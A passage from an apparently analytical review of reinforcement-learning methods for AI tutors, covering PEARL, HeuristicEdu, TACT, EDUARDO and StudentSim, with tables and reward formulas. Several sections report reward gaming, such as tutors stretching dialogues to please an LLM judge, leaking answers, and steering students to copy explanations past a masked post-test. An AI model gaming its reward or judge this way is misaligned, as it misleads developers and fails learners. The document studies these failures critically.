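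Separate advantages also magnify small differences, including those from noise in the judge. To limit this, the program first rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

### Dialogues that kept getting longer

Reinforcement learning on the judge's scores raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but it also lengthened the dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The judge rewards asking questions, prompting reflection and encouraging the student, and each extra round gives the tutor another chance to do these things, though a real student might have stopped much earlier.

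Chang and colleagues added a mild penalty for length. Ten extra turns lower a score of 0.7 to 0.68, and no number of turns can lower it below 0.6. Even so, the average length fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. GRPO-style normalization probably explains why such a small penalty worked. When every dialogue in a group has the same rounded score for a quality, they differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage. The judge's scores for guidance and adaptation fell somewhat, but its overall average rose to 92.9.

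### Judges and teachers compared

PEARL's judge is a language model that Chang and colleagues trained on 803,000 sets of scores and explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. The same judge supplied the reward and produced the figures above, so Chang and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. They also asked experienced teachers to compare pairs of complete dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them. In the last column, ties count as half.

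| Tutor | PEARL's own judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Teachers' preference for PEARL over this tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 79.6 | 69.1 | 66% |
| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 41% |

Training improved the tutor on all three measures. PEARL's own judge rates the trained tutor slightly above GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and the teachers rate it below. This is what one would expect if the tutor had partly learned to produce what PEARL's judge scores highly. Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't a fully independent check, since a closely related model produced the scores used to train PEARL's judge.

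In one of the dialogues printed by Chang and colleagues, the simulated student wrongly adds $\sqrt{7}$ and $6x\sqrt{7}$ to get $7x\sqrt{7}$. The tutor replies that both terms share the factor $\sqrt{7}$ and asks the student to factor it out. Chang and colleagues present this as good guidance, but it would count as telling under Macina and colleagues' stricter 2026 definition.

### Removing the penalty for directness

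Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a tutor called HeuristicEdu for the science questions of Chinese primary-school children, such as why the sky is blue. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 797 dialogues and then applied GRPO with the reward

$$R=0.4\,R_{\text{cog}}+0.4\,R_{\text{eng}}-0.2\,R_{\text{dir}}$$

For $R_{\text{cog}}$, a judge places the child's question and the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking from remembering to creating, and the reward is the rise in level divided by five. $R_{\text{eng}}$ is based on features that tend to keep children asking, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. $R_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of a question's key terms that the tutor uses before the child does.

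The test had 30 questions. The tutor succeeded if a simulated child stated the right idea within four rounds and the tutor never used a key term.

| Tutor | Successes out of 30 | Dialogues with a leaked term |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with a prompt | 9 | 9 |
| After imitation | 15 | 8 |
| GRPO with all three terms | 13 | 7 |
| GRPO without the directness term | 19 | 4 |

The tutor trained without a penalty for using key terms used them least. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the use of scientific words in general, including those that would have made good clues, and so worked against the reward for engagement.

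Chance is a simpler explanation. The leakage figures differ by three dialogues. The success rates differ by 0.20, which is above the 0.10 below which Wang and colleagues treat gaps as only indicative, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.13. The paper's other runs also point to instability. In a search over nine weightings, every run with a directness weight of at least 0.2 and an engagement weight of at most 0.4 scored below zero on a combined measure, the success rate minus half the leakage rate. The tutor with all three terms falls within that range, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, but scored 0.32.

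Counting terms is also a crude test of leakage, because a tutor can explain that air scatters blue light more than red without saying "Rayleigh scattering".

### One reply at a time in English lessons

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use no simulated student in *TACT*. They took 260 real online English lessons, in which two teachers chatted with 13 learners, and labelled the teachers' messages with 13 strategies, such as giving a hint or flagging an error. In one lesson, a learner wrote "The unemployment is high in the whole country", and the teacher flagged the error by answering that it was definitely not "the unemployment", leaving the learner to correct it.

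In training, Qwen3.5-4B reads a lesson up to some point and writes the teacher's next message. A judge that can see the real teacher's message and its strategy scores the model's message from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including the choice of strategy and how much work it leaves to the learner. The reward is the average score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus small bonuses. If the tutor leaks an answer or helps too much, it loses a full point, which is enough to cancel a perfect average.

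On 78 test contexts, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.83, and the share of replies that gave too much help fell from 35% to 3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both supplied the reward and graded the test, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also asked 50 English learners to chat with four anonymous tutors and rate each from 1 to 7. The trained tutor averaged 5.54 and the untrained model 5.15. On a scale from 0 to 1, that gain is 0.065, about a third of the gain in the judge's scores, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the learners and the judge rated different qualities. The learners' rating of how well the tutor helped them correct their own mistakes, which comes closest to measuring learning, rose least.

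### Good teaching or a good score

Process rewards can credit a good question even when the student ultimately fails, and they work for subjects without a single right answer. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, note that rewarding verifiable answers rules out subjects where understanding is open-ended. English conversation is such a subject, so Yang and colleagues could not have trained their tutor by rewarding correct final answers.

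The disadvantage is that the tutor learns whatever the judge scores highly, and judges are least reliable when dialogues are similar in quality. Chang and colleagues compared their judge with teachers on 300 pairs of dialogues. It agreed with the teachers on 94% of the pairs that differed clearly but only 69% of the close pairs. Training depends on close comparisons because GRPO compares several dialogues by one tutor on one problem, and many of those will be similar in quality. MathTutorBench's reward model, which was built to rate single replies, agreed with the teachers on 51% of the pairs, which is about chance.

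Only two of the four projects measured what the student could do. Wei and colleagues report the gain in solve rate, but only on the tutored problem and while the student can still see the dialogue. Wang and colleagues check whether the simulated child states the idea, but they don't subtract what the child could have said at the start, and the child is a large language model that probably already knows why the sky is blue. Chang and colleagues have no post-test, although their judge checks whether the tutor led the student to the right answer. Yang and colleagues collected learners' opinions of the tutor, but learners can misjudge how much they learned, as they did in the Turkish experiment.

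Chang and colleagues' simulator already records which skills the student has mastered, so they could have rewarded the tutor for increasing the number of mastered skills. Tio and colleagues reward mastery directly. Their program, which chooses the next subtopic to teach, earns 10 points when a simulated student masters the whole topic and loses 0.1 for every other step. But as long as the prerequisites are in place, the simulated student masters a subtopic after a preset number of successful exchanges, regardless of how well it is explained. The program can therefore learn a good order for the subtopics from this reward, but not how to explain them.

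## A tutor whose student is tested on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues still use the student's test results as the reward, but they change the test so that telling the student the answer should no longer raise the reward. In their method, EDUARDO, the simulated student takes its post-test on a new problem, without access to anything the tutor wrote. They trained four tutors this way from Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion weights, using the same settings for each. The student is Llama-3.1-8B, as in the TutorRL experiments. The tutor receives the problem without its solution, so it has to solve the problem as well as teach it.

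### A second version of every problem

Each lesson uses a pair of problems. In one pair, the tutor and student discuss the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The method is the same, but the answers are 53 and 50, so a student who has only memorized the first answer fails the test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second versions by changing the numbers or the story. It then solved each new problem in a fresh context, without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the problem only if its answer matched the intended one. They also rejected versions that the student model already solved more than 75% of the time, and versions whose success rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. The published set contains 8,671 pairs. On average, the student alone solves the originals 29% of the time and the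 new versions 28%.

The check catches wrong answers, but it doesn't establish that both problems call for the same method. In one original problem, $m$ is a root of $x^2-2x-7=0$ and the student must find $m^2-2m+1$. In its partner, $r$ is a root of $x^2-5x-4=0$ and the student must find $r^2-5r+10$. Substituting from the equation solves both, but a student might also notice that $m^2-2m+1$ is $(m-1)^2$, which doesn't help with the second problem.

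### What the student can still read

When the lesson ends, the program replaces every tutor message with the word "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages in place. The student model then attempts the new problem 16 times with this edited transcript in view. The placeholders preserve the usual alternation between speakers, so a drop in the score reflects the missing content rather than an unfamiliar format. This masked post-test simulates an exam without AI, which *The Effortless Trap* (2026) calls the whole evidence that a student can think without the tool.

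The average-speed problem from the credit-assignment examples shows the effect of each change. In the lesson, the trip out is at 30 miles an hour and the trip back is at 50, so the answer is 37.5. Suppose the new problem has a trip out at 40 and back at 60, so the answer is 48. The table gives the expected outcome for a student that reuses whatever text it can see.

| What happens in the lesson | Same problem, full transcript | Same problem, tutor hidden | New problem, tutor hidden |
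|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor gives the full solution and the student says thanks | Helps | No help | No help |
| The tutor gives the answer and the student repeats "37.5" | Helps | Helps | No help |
| The tutor explains the method and the student writes it out again | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The student works out the method after a question | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The last two rows are the same in every column because the mask removes text according to who wrote it, and in both lessons the student wrote "total distance divided by total time". A person who had worked that out would probably remember it better than one who had copied it down, but for a model with fixed weights the two lines of text are identical.

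### From sixteen attempts to a reward

Let $p_{\text{pre}}$ be the student's success rate on the new problem without any lesson, which the researchers measure in advance with 16 attempts, and let $p_{\text{post}}$ be its success rate after the lesson. The learning gain is the normalized gain that Chi used for the physics tutor, except that it leaves losses undivided:

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}}>p_{\text{pre}}\\[2ex] p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

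Suppose the student gets 4 of 16 attempts right before the lesson and 7 of 16 after it. The rate has risen by 0.1875 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.25. If the student gets only 2 right after the lesson, the gain is −0.125.

The program then reduces a positive gain if the tutor writes too much. It does not penalize messages of up to 150 tokens (whole words or pieces of words) or private reasoning of up to 512 tokens per turn. If every message were 300 tokens long, the gain of 0.25 would fall to 0.125.

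The formula enlarges gains but not losses, so chance alone produces a small positive reward on average. If a lesson changes nothing, the average reward is about +0.05 when the student's true success rate is one half and about +0.01 when it is one quarter.

A dialogue receives its gain as reward only if it passes two gates. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges each gate three times, and the majority decides. The correctness gate fails a dialogue if the tutor makes a mathematical error, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. The other gate fails a dialogue if the tutor leaks the solution, under the strict definition that Macina and colleagues also applied to TutorRL. A dialogue that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2, however well the student did on the test.

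The penalty in TutorRL had to be large enough to outweigh the extra success that leaking brings. A gate would have the same problem if the student could read the answer during the test. Suppose leaking then produced a gain of 0.8 and guiding a gain of 0.4, and a caught leak received a reward of −0.2. If the judge caught a share $p$ of the leaks, the average reward for leaking would be $0.8(1-p)-0.2p$, which is more than 0.4 whenever $p$ is below 40%. Now suppose both kinds of lesson produce a gain of 0.24 on the masked test with a new problem. Leaking then has a lower average reward than guiding even if the judge catches only a few leaks. Macina and colleagues could therefore use one penalty for all four tutors.

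GRPO's comparison within a group could still be a problem when a tutor leaks almost every time. The untrained Qwen3-14B leaked in 98% of its dialogues. EDUARDO compares 16 dialogues on each problem, so at that rate only about three groups in ten would contain even one dialogue without a leak. When one does, GRPO's formula gives that dialogue a large advantage, +3.87 if it earns +0.2 and the other 15 earn −0.2. Training reduced this model's leakage to 32%.

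### Removing one safeguard at a time

Macina and colleagues tested the method's three parts by retraining the smallest tutor with one part missing at a time. They measured the gain and leakage on 494 problems kept out of training, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The last column gives the tutor's win rate on MathDial conversations, according to MathTutorBench's reward model.

| Training of the 4-billion-weight tutor | Gain on new problems | Leakage | Preferred to human teachers |
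|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without near-transfer problems | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking (unreliable) | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The gains are almost identical, each with a margin of error of about 0.04, but leakage varies widely. Without the gates, the tutor leaked in almost twice as many dialogues as with the full method, and the student did about as well on the test.

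The researchers mark the run without masking as unreliable. In that run, 27% of the tutor's messages were empty because its private reasoning had used up the space, and the program cut off 40% of the dialogues. An empty message can't leak anything, so the 13% figure is not evidence that a tutor leaks less without the mask.

Each row also comes from a single training run at one model size. The published margins of error cover the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs. In the TutorRL experiments, leakage rose by eight points when the penalty increased from 0.75 to 1, although a larger penalty was expected to reduce it. The gap between 31% and 61% is probably too large to come from variation between runs, but the gap between 31% and 47% is less secure. Macina and colleagues say that the runs indicate which behaviour each part affects but don't prove that each part is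 necessary.

### Why the reward was indifferent to telling

Macina and colleagues' central finding is that a reward for learning does not by itself favor teaching over telling the student the answer. As they expected, testing the student on an unseen problem made leaking answers useless to the tutor. But leaking did not lower the reward either, so training did not discourage it. If the leaking dialogues score the same on average as the others in their group, the tutor keeps whatever habits it had before.

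Tutors that leaked at very different rates also produced similar gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5% of its dialogues and produced a gain of +0.21, while the untrained Qwen3-14B leaked in 98% and produced +0.19. The researchers conclude that the simulated gain is a weak measure for ranking tutors.

Students may make part of the gain with hardly any teaching. Before training, the 4-billion-weight tutor sent empty messages 70% of the time, and its students still gained 0.10. Writing about one problem seems to help this student model with a similar one, perhaps because its earlier attempt serves as a draft. During development, the researchers also saw tutors fill the conversation with empty turns while the student improved unaided. Training raised the 4-billion-weight tutor's gain to 0.25, but it also cut the share of empty messages to under 4%, so some of the improvement came from the tutor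 saying anything at all.

### Carrying the tutor's words past the mask

Leaking can help on a new problem because the student copies the tutor's explanation. A tutor can state the method and then ask the student to put it in its own words. The mask deletes the tutor's explanation but leaves the student's copy. The student model's prompt makes copying likely because it mentions a test at the end and includes advice to cooperate with the teacher, who knows more mathematics.

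Macina and colleagues guarded against this in the correctness gate, which also fails a tutor that asks the student to repeat what the tutor has just said. Because a student may also copy without being asked, the researchers read sample conversations and used a separate judge to score how much of the work the student had done independently. They used this score to monitor training but left it out of the reward.

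One result suggests that the tutor trained without gates had learned to make students copy. The researchers also tested the student on the tutored problem itself, with the tutor's words hidden. The untrained Qwen models that leaked in over 90% of their dialogues produced gains of about 0.2 on this test, compared with 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as one would expect if their students read the solutions without writing much down. The tutor trained without gates leaked in 61% of its dialogues but produced a gain of 0.38. If its leaking dialogues had helped as little as those of the untrained models, and its other dialogues as much as Gemini's, the average would have been about 0.28. This is only a clue because the comparison involves different models, but the gain beyond 0.28 had to come from something the students wrote.

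### Results on outside benchmarks

Because the simulated gain separates tutors poorly, Macina and colleagues base their claims about teaching quality on benchmarks not used in training. On MathDial, the reward model's preference for the tutor over human teachers rose from 30% to 78% for the 4-billion-weight tutor and from 38% to 82% for the 9-billion-weight tutor. It hardly changed for the 14-billion-weight tutor (70% to 71%). The next table compares the largest tutor with the model it started from and with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second set of human replies comes from tutoring conversations on Eedi, an online mathematics platform.

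| | Qwen3.8-27B before training | EDUARDO-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to human teachers, MathDial | 82.4% | 89.2% | 74.6% |
| Preferred to human teachers, Eedi | 84.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| Gain on new problems | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Leakage | 8.9% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| Correctness over whole dialogues, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.85 |

EDUARDO-27B has the best result of any tested tutor on MathDial, but it falls slightly behind its starting model on Eedi. Its leakage did not improve either, although the untrained model already leaked little. Its correctness dropped, which is more surprising because one of the two gates exists to prevent errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all the correctness scores, including its own, so its lead in correctness is suspect, but this doesn't explain why the trained tutor scored below the untrained one. On MathTutorBench, EDUARDO-27B averages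 0.79 on the tasks about understanding and guiding students, compared with 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, describes TutorMoments, a benchmark that tests whether a tutor gives the right amount of help at a given moment. Experienced teachers read transcripts of real online lessons and marked points where the tutor should have made the work more accessible or asked more of the student. The tutor under test takes over at one of these points and exchanges five messages with a simulated student. A language model then judges whether the tutor supported the student when they needed it, challenged them when they were ready, and avoided helping too much.

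Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments twice, once with a plain instruction to tutor well and once with a prompt explaining what the benchmark measures. Each cell below gives the two results in that order.

| Tutor | Support when needed | Challenge when ready | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
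| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.94 |

With the plain instruction, EDUARDO-27B scores highest on supporting students and on avoiding too much help, and it comes close to Claude on challenging them. It also writes less than half as much private reasoning as Claude, partly because the reward penalizes long reasoning. When the prompt explains the criteria, the larger commercial models are clearly better at challenging students and at avoiding too much help. A developer who can write a good prompt for one of those models may therefore gain little from this training beyond a cheaper, faster tutor.

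The scores also depend on the judge. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, with a different judge and simulated student and 520 moments, Claude Opus 4.8 with the plain prompt scored 0.62, 0.21 and 0.46 on the three measures. They found that their judge missed about 45% of the cases in which teachers saw a tutor push for more demanding work, so the challenge column is the least certain. They have not yet tested whether real students learn more from tutors with high scores.

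### Moves gained and lost

Macina and colleagues also sorted the messages from the plain-prompt runs into the 13 kinds of teaching move that Zhang and colleagues had defined.

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
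| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The leakage gate accounts for the tutor explaining less and supplying fewer answers. The tutor also asks for justification more often, although the reward has no term for this. A student who explains why a method works writes the method in its own message, which stays visible when the tutor's words are hidden. In one replay, the untrained model explained why a sequence that grows by 2 each time is arithmetic and one that doubles is not. EDUARDO-27B asked the student to explain the difference, and the student did.

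Macina and colleagues call this a discovery by the optimizer, but the training prompt contained a strong hint: it said that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. Also, the largest increase was in guiding questions, which Zhang and colleagues class as support, not challenge, because they can lead a student step by step to an answer without much thought. In another replay, EDUARDO-27B asks for the second term of a sequence, then for the rule stated in the problem, and then what to do with the 6 to find the next term, so the student only has to read out the problem and multiply six by three.

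Training also stopped the tutor from stepping back to let the student work independently, and the share of this move fell to 0.0%. Teachers call this gradual withdrawal of help *fading*. It gives students practice at deciding what to do next and shows the tutor whether they can manage alone.

The tutor has learned to stop fading its help because each lesson covers a single problem, so fading earns no reward. Suppose a student who has just had close guidance has a 45% chance of solving the next problem, and a student whose tutor stepped back has a 40% chance. After three more problems, the guided student might reach 50% and the more independent student 65%. A reward given after the first problem favours close guidance because it doesn't count the later advantage. The simulated student also can't become dependent on help, since its weights stay fixed.

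Developers could instead write fading into the program as a rule. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a programming tutor that gives a little more help each time the learner fails to use the last hint and returns to the lightest help as soon as the learner uses one. In their study, 131 adults each used this tutor, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that only asks questions. The fading tutor gave the complete answer in about 6% of sessions, compared with about 17% for the question-only tutor, and learners found it less frustrating than the question-only tutor. These comparisons concern how people worked with the tutor, so they don't establish that fading by this rule teaches more.

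### When test scores rise and learning doesn't

Schools have long experience with tests that become targets. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* uses the term *test score inflation* for gains on high-stakes exams that exceed gains on low-stakes tests of the same subject. It compares state exams with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for individual schools, and finds considerable inflation in several states with quite different exams.

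In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994 while the state's NAEP scores slipped slightly. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state test gains were therefore "bogus". Texas reported large gains for minority students in the 1990s, but NAEP showed much smaller ones. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* began after its researchers noticed an unusual relationship between scores on the Texas exam and scores on tests they had given some students.

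All these studies rely on a second test that teachers had no reason to prepare for. EDUARDO has no close equivalent to this test. MathDial, Eedi and TutorMoments provide outside judgements of the tutor's messages, but the only measure of what the student can do is the kind of test used in training. The outside results mostly improved along with the simulated gain, which is reassuring about the tutor's style, but they don't measure whether the student would also score higher on a different test of the same mathematics.

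A test taken later can also give a different result from one taken during or just after practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. The program randomly assigned some students to a mastery rule that required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. In the first exercise, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but on a short test a week later, the rule alone had produced no clear gain. A tutor rewarded for streaks of correct answers would have learned to enforce the rule.

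The most encouraging result in the delayed test came from students who had both the mastery rule and an AI tutor designed to avoid direct answers. They scored about three points higher on a practised question than students who had the rule without the AI, though this difference was only marginally significant, and they scored no higher on a question from an unpractised topic. Testing each student on both practised and unpractised topics helps separate the effect of the lesson from differences between students.

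### Better tests and their cost in simulation

A typical EDUARDO run has 100 training steps with 256 dialogues each, or 25,600 in all. The tutor writes about 41 million tokens, the judge gives about 154,000 verdicts, and the student makes about 410,000 post-test attempts. This takes 10 to 12 hours on eight processors, with the student and the judge running on other machines. The table gives estimates of what other tests would add to a run of the same size.

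| Added test | Weakness it addresses | Approximate extra work |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that uses the same idea in an unfamiliar setting | Notes that help only with close copies of the problem | 410,000 student attempts, plus writing and checking the problems |
| The same lessons with a different student model | A tutor that fits one student's habits | 25,600 more dialogues with their tests and verdicts |
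| Lessons of four problems, with a test at the end | No reward for fading | 123 million more tutor tokens |
| A test after simulated forgetting | Gains that last only as long as the lesson | Little computing, but a model of forgetting fitted to human data |
| A test without any transcript, after training the student on its own messages | Notes that the student can read but hasn't learned | 25,600 separate training runs for the student |

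A test in an unfamiliar setting is the easiest to add, because the student can take it right after the existing one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) used a similar test with human students in a British classroom trial, measuring whether those who had received help on one unit could then answer a question from the next. Google's LearnLM raised their success rate by about ten percentage points compared with prewritten hints.

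Longer lessons are necessary for fading but might not be enough. The tutor would still get no reward for stepping back unless independent work left the student with better notes than guided work. Rewarding the tutor for problems the student solves alone during the lesson would directly encourage stepping back. Longer lessons would also make credit assignment harder, since one score would have to cover four times as many messages.

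A delayed test depends more on the simulated student than on computing power. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't forget anything while the text is in view, so waiting a simulated week changes nothing. A program could delete some of the student's notes before the test, but someone has to decide which ones, and that choice amounts to a learner model. For vocabulary, researchers can base this model on data. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) trains a scheduler with a reward for retention, using simulated learners whose starting states are sampled from the study records of the MaiMemo learning platform. Comparable records of people recalling a mathematical method weeks after a conversation are much harder to find than the common records of people revisiting the same word many times.

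Training the student on each lesson would come closest to human learning. Cetin and colleagues did something similar to check their explanations, but they trained one student on a whole set of lessons. Training a separate student for every dialogue would take far too much computation to use as a reward, though researchers could occasionally use such a test to check a finished tutor.

The tutor can learn to exploit any test that counts toward its reward, so researchers need to keep some tests out of the reward. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes a project to build audit questions into ordinary state exams and compare students' results on those questions with their results on the rest of the exam, which could reveal score inflation at individual schools. A similar audit with simulated students could end every tenth dialogue with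 16 extra attempts at an unrewarded problem. This would add about 41,000 attempts to a run, a tenth of what the post-test already uses. If the rewarded score kept rising while the unrewarded one stayed flat, the researchers could stop the training.

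## Chess tutors trained on different simulated students

Macina and colleagues varied the test but used the same student, Llama-3.1-8B, for all four tutors. *StudentSim*, a paper mostly by researchers at Microsoft Research, varies the student instead. The team trained simulated students on the records of real learners, then trained one chess tutor with such a student and another with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model prompted to play the learner.

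### Two measures of a simulated student

A single learner often leaves few records. Half the learners in the researchers' collection of English essays wrote three or fewer, for example. The researchers therefore trained each simulator in two stages. For chess, they trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on 100,000 records of 100 players from the chess site Lichess, then on 1,000 records of one player. They built 30 simulated chess players this way, along with 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. In a test with three chess players, simulators trained in this way predicted a player's moves 51% of the time, compared with 46% when the first stage used only that player's own 1,000 records, repeated 100 times.

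*Behavioural fidelity* is how often a simulator gives the response that its own learner gave. *Guidance responsiveness* is how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's advice. For chess player $i$ the two are

$$\mathcal{F}_i=\frac{\text{positions where }\hat m=m}{\text{all positions tested}},\qquad \mathcal{R}_i=\frac{\text{mistakes where }\hat m^*=m^*}{\text{all mistakes tested}}$$

The positions and mistakes come from the player's later games. At each position, $m$ is the move the player made and $\hat m$ is the simulator's prediction. After a mistake, the simulator reads advice about it and chooses a new move, $\hat m^*$. The target $m^*$ is the best move according to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human.

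| Simulated chess player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Maia2, a program that predicts human moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Maia2 can't read advice, so its 0.27 is how often it picks the engine's move anyway.

StudentSim's fidelity lead over GPT-5.4 in chess is partly due to extra information. Its chess prompt includes Maia2's five most likely moves with their probabilities, which the researchers left out of GPT-5.4's prompt so that its score would reflect only its own picture of the player. StudentSim also leads Maia2 by six points. In English and mathematics, StudentSim and GPT-5.4 read the same prompt, and the gap is much smaller, at 0.56 against 0.51 for English and 0.64 against 0.61 for mathematics.

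The mathematics figure looks even weaker beside a simple baseline. For each problem, the simulator chooses between the student's own answer and three common answers from other students. The student's own answer was correct in 70.6% of the test records, so a program that always chose the correct answer would score at least 0.71, higher than every simulator in the test. That program would be useless for training a tutor because it would never make a mistake. A score that counts right and wrong answers together can hide how well a simulator reproduces the errors the tutor has to work on.

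### Students who nearly always take the advice

The chess players in the data never read any advice. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wrote it afterwards in four styles, given the engine's analysis. The table shows how often each simulated player then chose the engine's move.

| What the advice does | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the mistake and gives the correction | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Compares the move with better ones | 77.0% | 95.8% |
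| Explains the plan the position calls for | 62.2% | 90.8% |
| Only asks questions | 51.7% | 76.5% |

Advice in the first style names the right move, so the simulator only has to copy it. The questions can also narrow the choice a lot. In one position, a player pushed a pawn when a queen check was much stronger, and the advice was to compare the push with "a forcing queen move that gives check from the queenside". At most four legal moves fit that description. StudentSim found the right one, while GPT-5.4 chose a queen check from the other side of the board.

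A human player who has just blundered might misread the advice, disagree with it, or understand it and still prefer a different good move. Responsiveness counts all of these as failures, so a simulator would score lower for behaving like a real player. The researchers defend the measure because a tutor's reward has to reflect whether the advice had the result the tutor intended. They leave it to controlled studies with people to determine what a particular student would really have done next. That is a reasonable division of work, but it means that a responsiveness score of 0.91 is evidence only that the simulated student can be taught, not that it is realistic.

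The simulator's readiness to follow advice also came almost entirely from the training mix. Responsiveness was 0.17 when none of the training records contained advice and 0.83 when 2.5% of them did, with no change in fidelity. The records contain no player who heard advice and ignored it, so nothing in them limits how obedient the simulator becomes. The researchers suggest that a different mix could produce a student who responds less to questions, but their own results make this doubtful. A simulator that had seen no question-only advice in training followed it 62% of the time, against 61% for one trained on all four styles. Simulating a stubborn student convincingly would probably require training examples in which the advice fails.

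### Three chess tutors

For the tutor experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can read an image of the board as well as text. They first trained it to imitate reference advice. Each episode of reinforcement learning then replays a real mistake. The tutor sees the position and the player's wrong move and writes one piece of advice, the simulated student chooses a new move, and Stockfish's evaluations give the reward:

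$$r_{\text{move}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{clip}(q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{wrong}},\ \pm1500)}{500}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the value of the position after the move, in hundredths of a pawn. An improvement of one pawn earns 0.20, five pawns earns 0.76, and fifteen or more earns 0.995. An illegal move earns −1.

There were three conditions. One tutor had no reinforcement learning at all. The second trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and $r_{\text{move}}$ as the whole reward. The third trained with StudentSim, and its reward had two extra factors:

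$$r=r_{\text{move}}\times e^{-2(1-p)}\times e^{-3b}$$

The number $p$ is the estimated probability that the advice is in the preferred style, which the researchers set to Socratic (teaching by asking questions). The number $b$ is a weighted average of the estimated probabilities of six kinds of error about the board, such as naming the wrong square or a piece that isn't there. Two small classifiers estimate these probabilities from the simulator's internal activations while it processes the advice.

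As a made-up example, suppose $p$ is 0.1 for advice that names the move and 0.9 for questions, and $b$ is 0.1 when the advice describes the board correctly and 0.5 when it doesn't.

| Advice | Student's improvement | Move quality only | With both factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the best move | 5 pawns | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Asks accurate questions | 2 pawns | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Asks questions about a piece that isn't there | 5 pawns | 0.76 | 0.14 |

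The move-quality reward ranks the accurate questions last, and the full reward ranks them first, although the student behaved identically in both columns. (The multiplication works badly when the student's new move is worse than the old one. The reward is then negative, and a factor below 1 shrinks the loss, so bad advice in the wrong style costs the tutor less than bad advice in the right one. Most new moves improve on a known mistake, so this should be rare.)

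Eight competitive chess players, rated up to 2200, then compared advice from the three tutors without knowing which tutor had written it. They produced 74 annotations covering 30 positions, rating all three tutors in each annotation. A response counted as accurate if the player marked no sentence in it as an actively misleading error. To rate personalization, the players imagined a student who prefers to learn from questions.

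| Tutor | Accurate responses | Guidance, 1 to 5 | Personalization, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim, with both extra factors | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The three tutors gave 56, 53 and 67 accurate responses out of 74. The difference of three between the first two could easily be chance. The difference of 14 between the last two is harder to attribute to chance, although the 74 annotations are not independent because several players often rated the same position.

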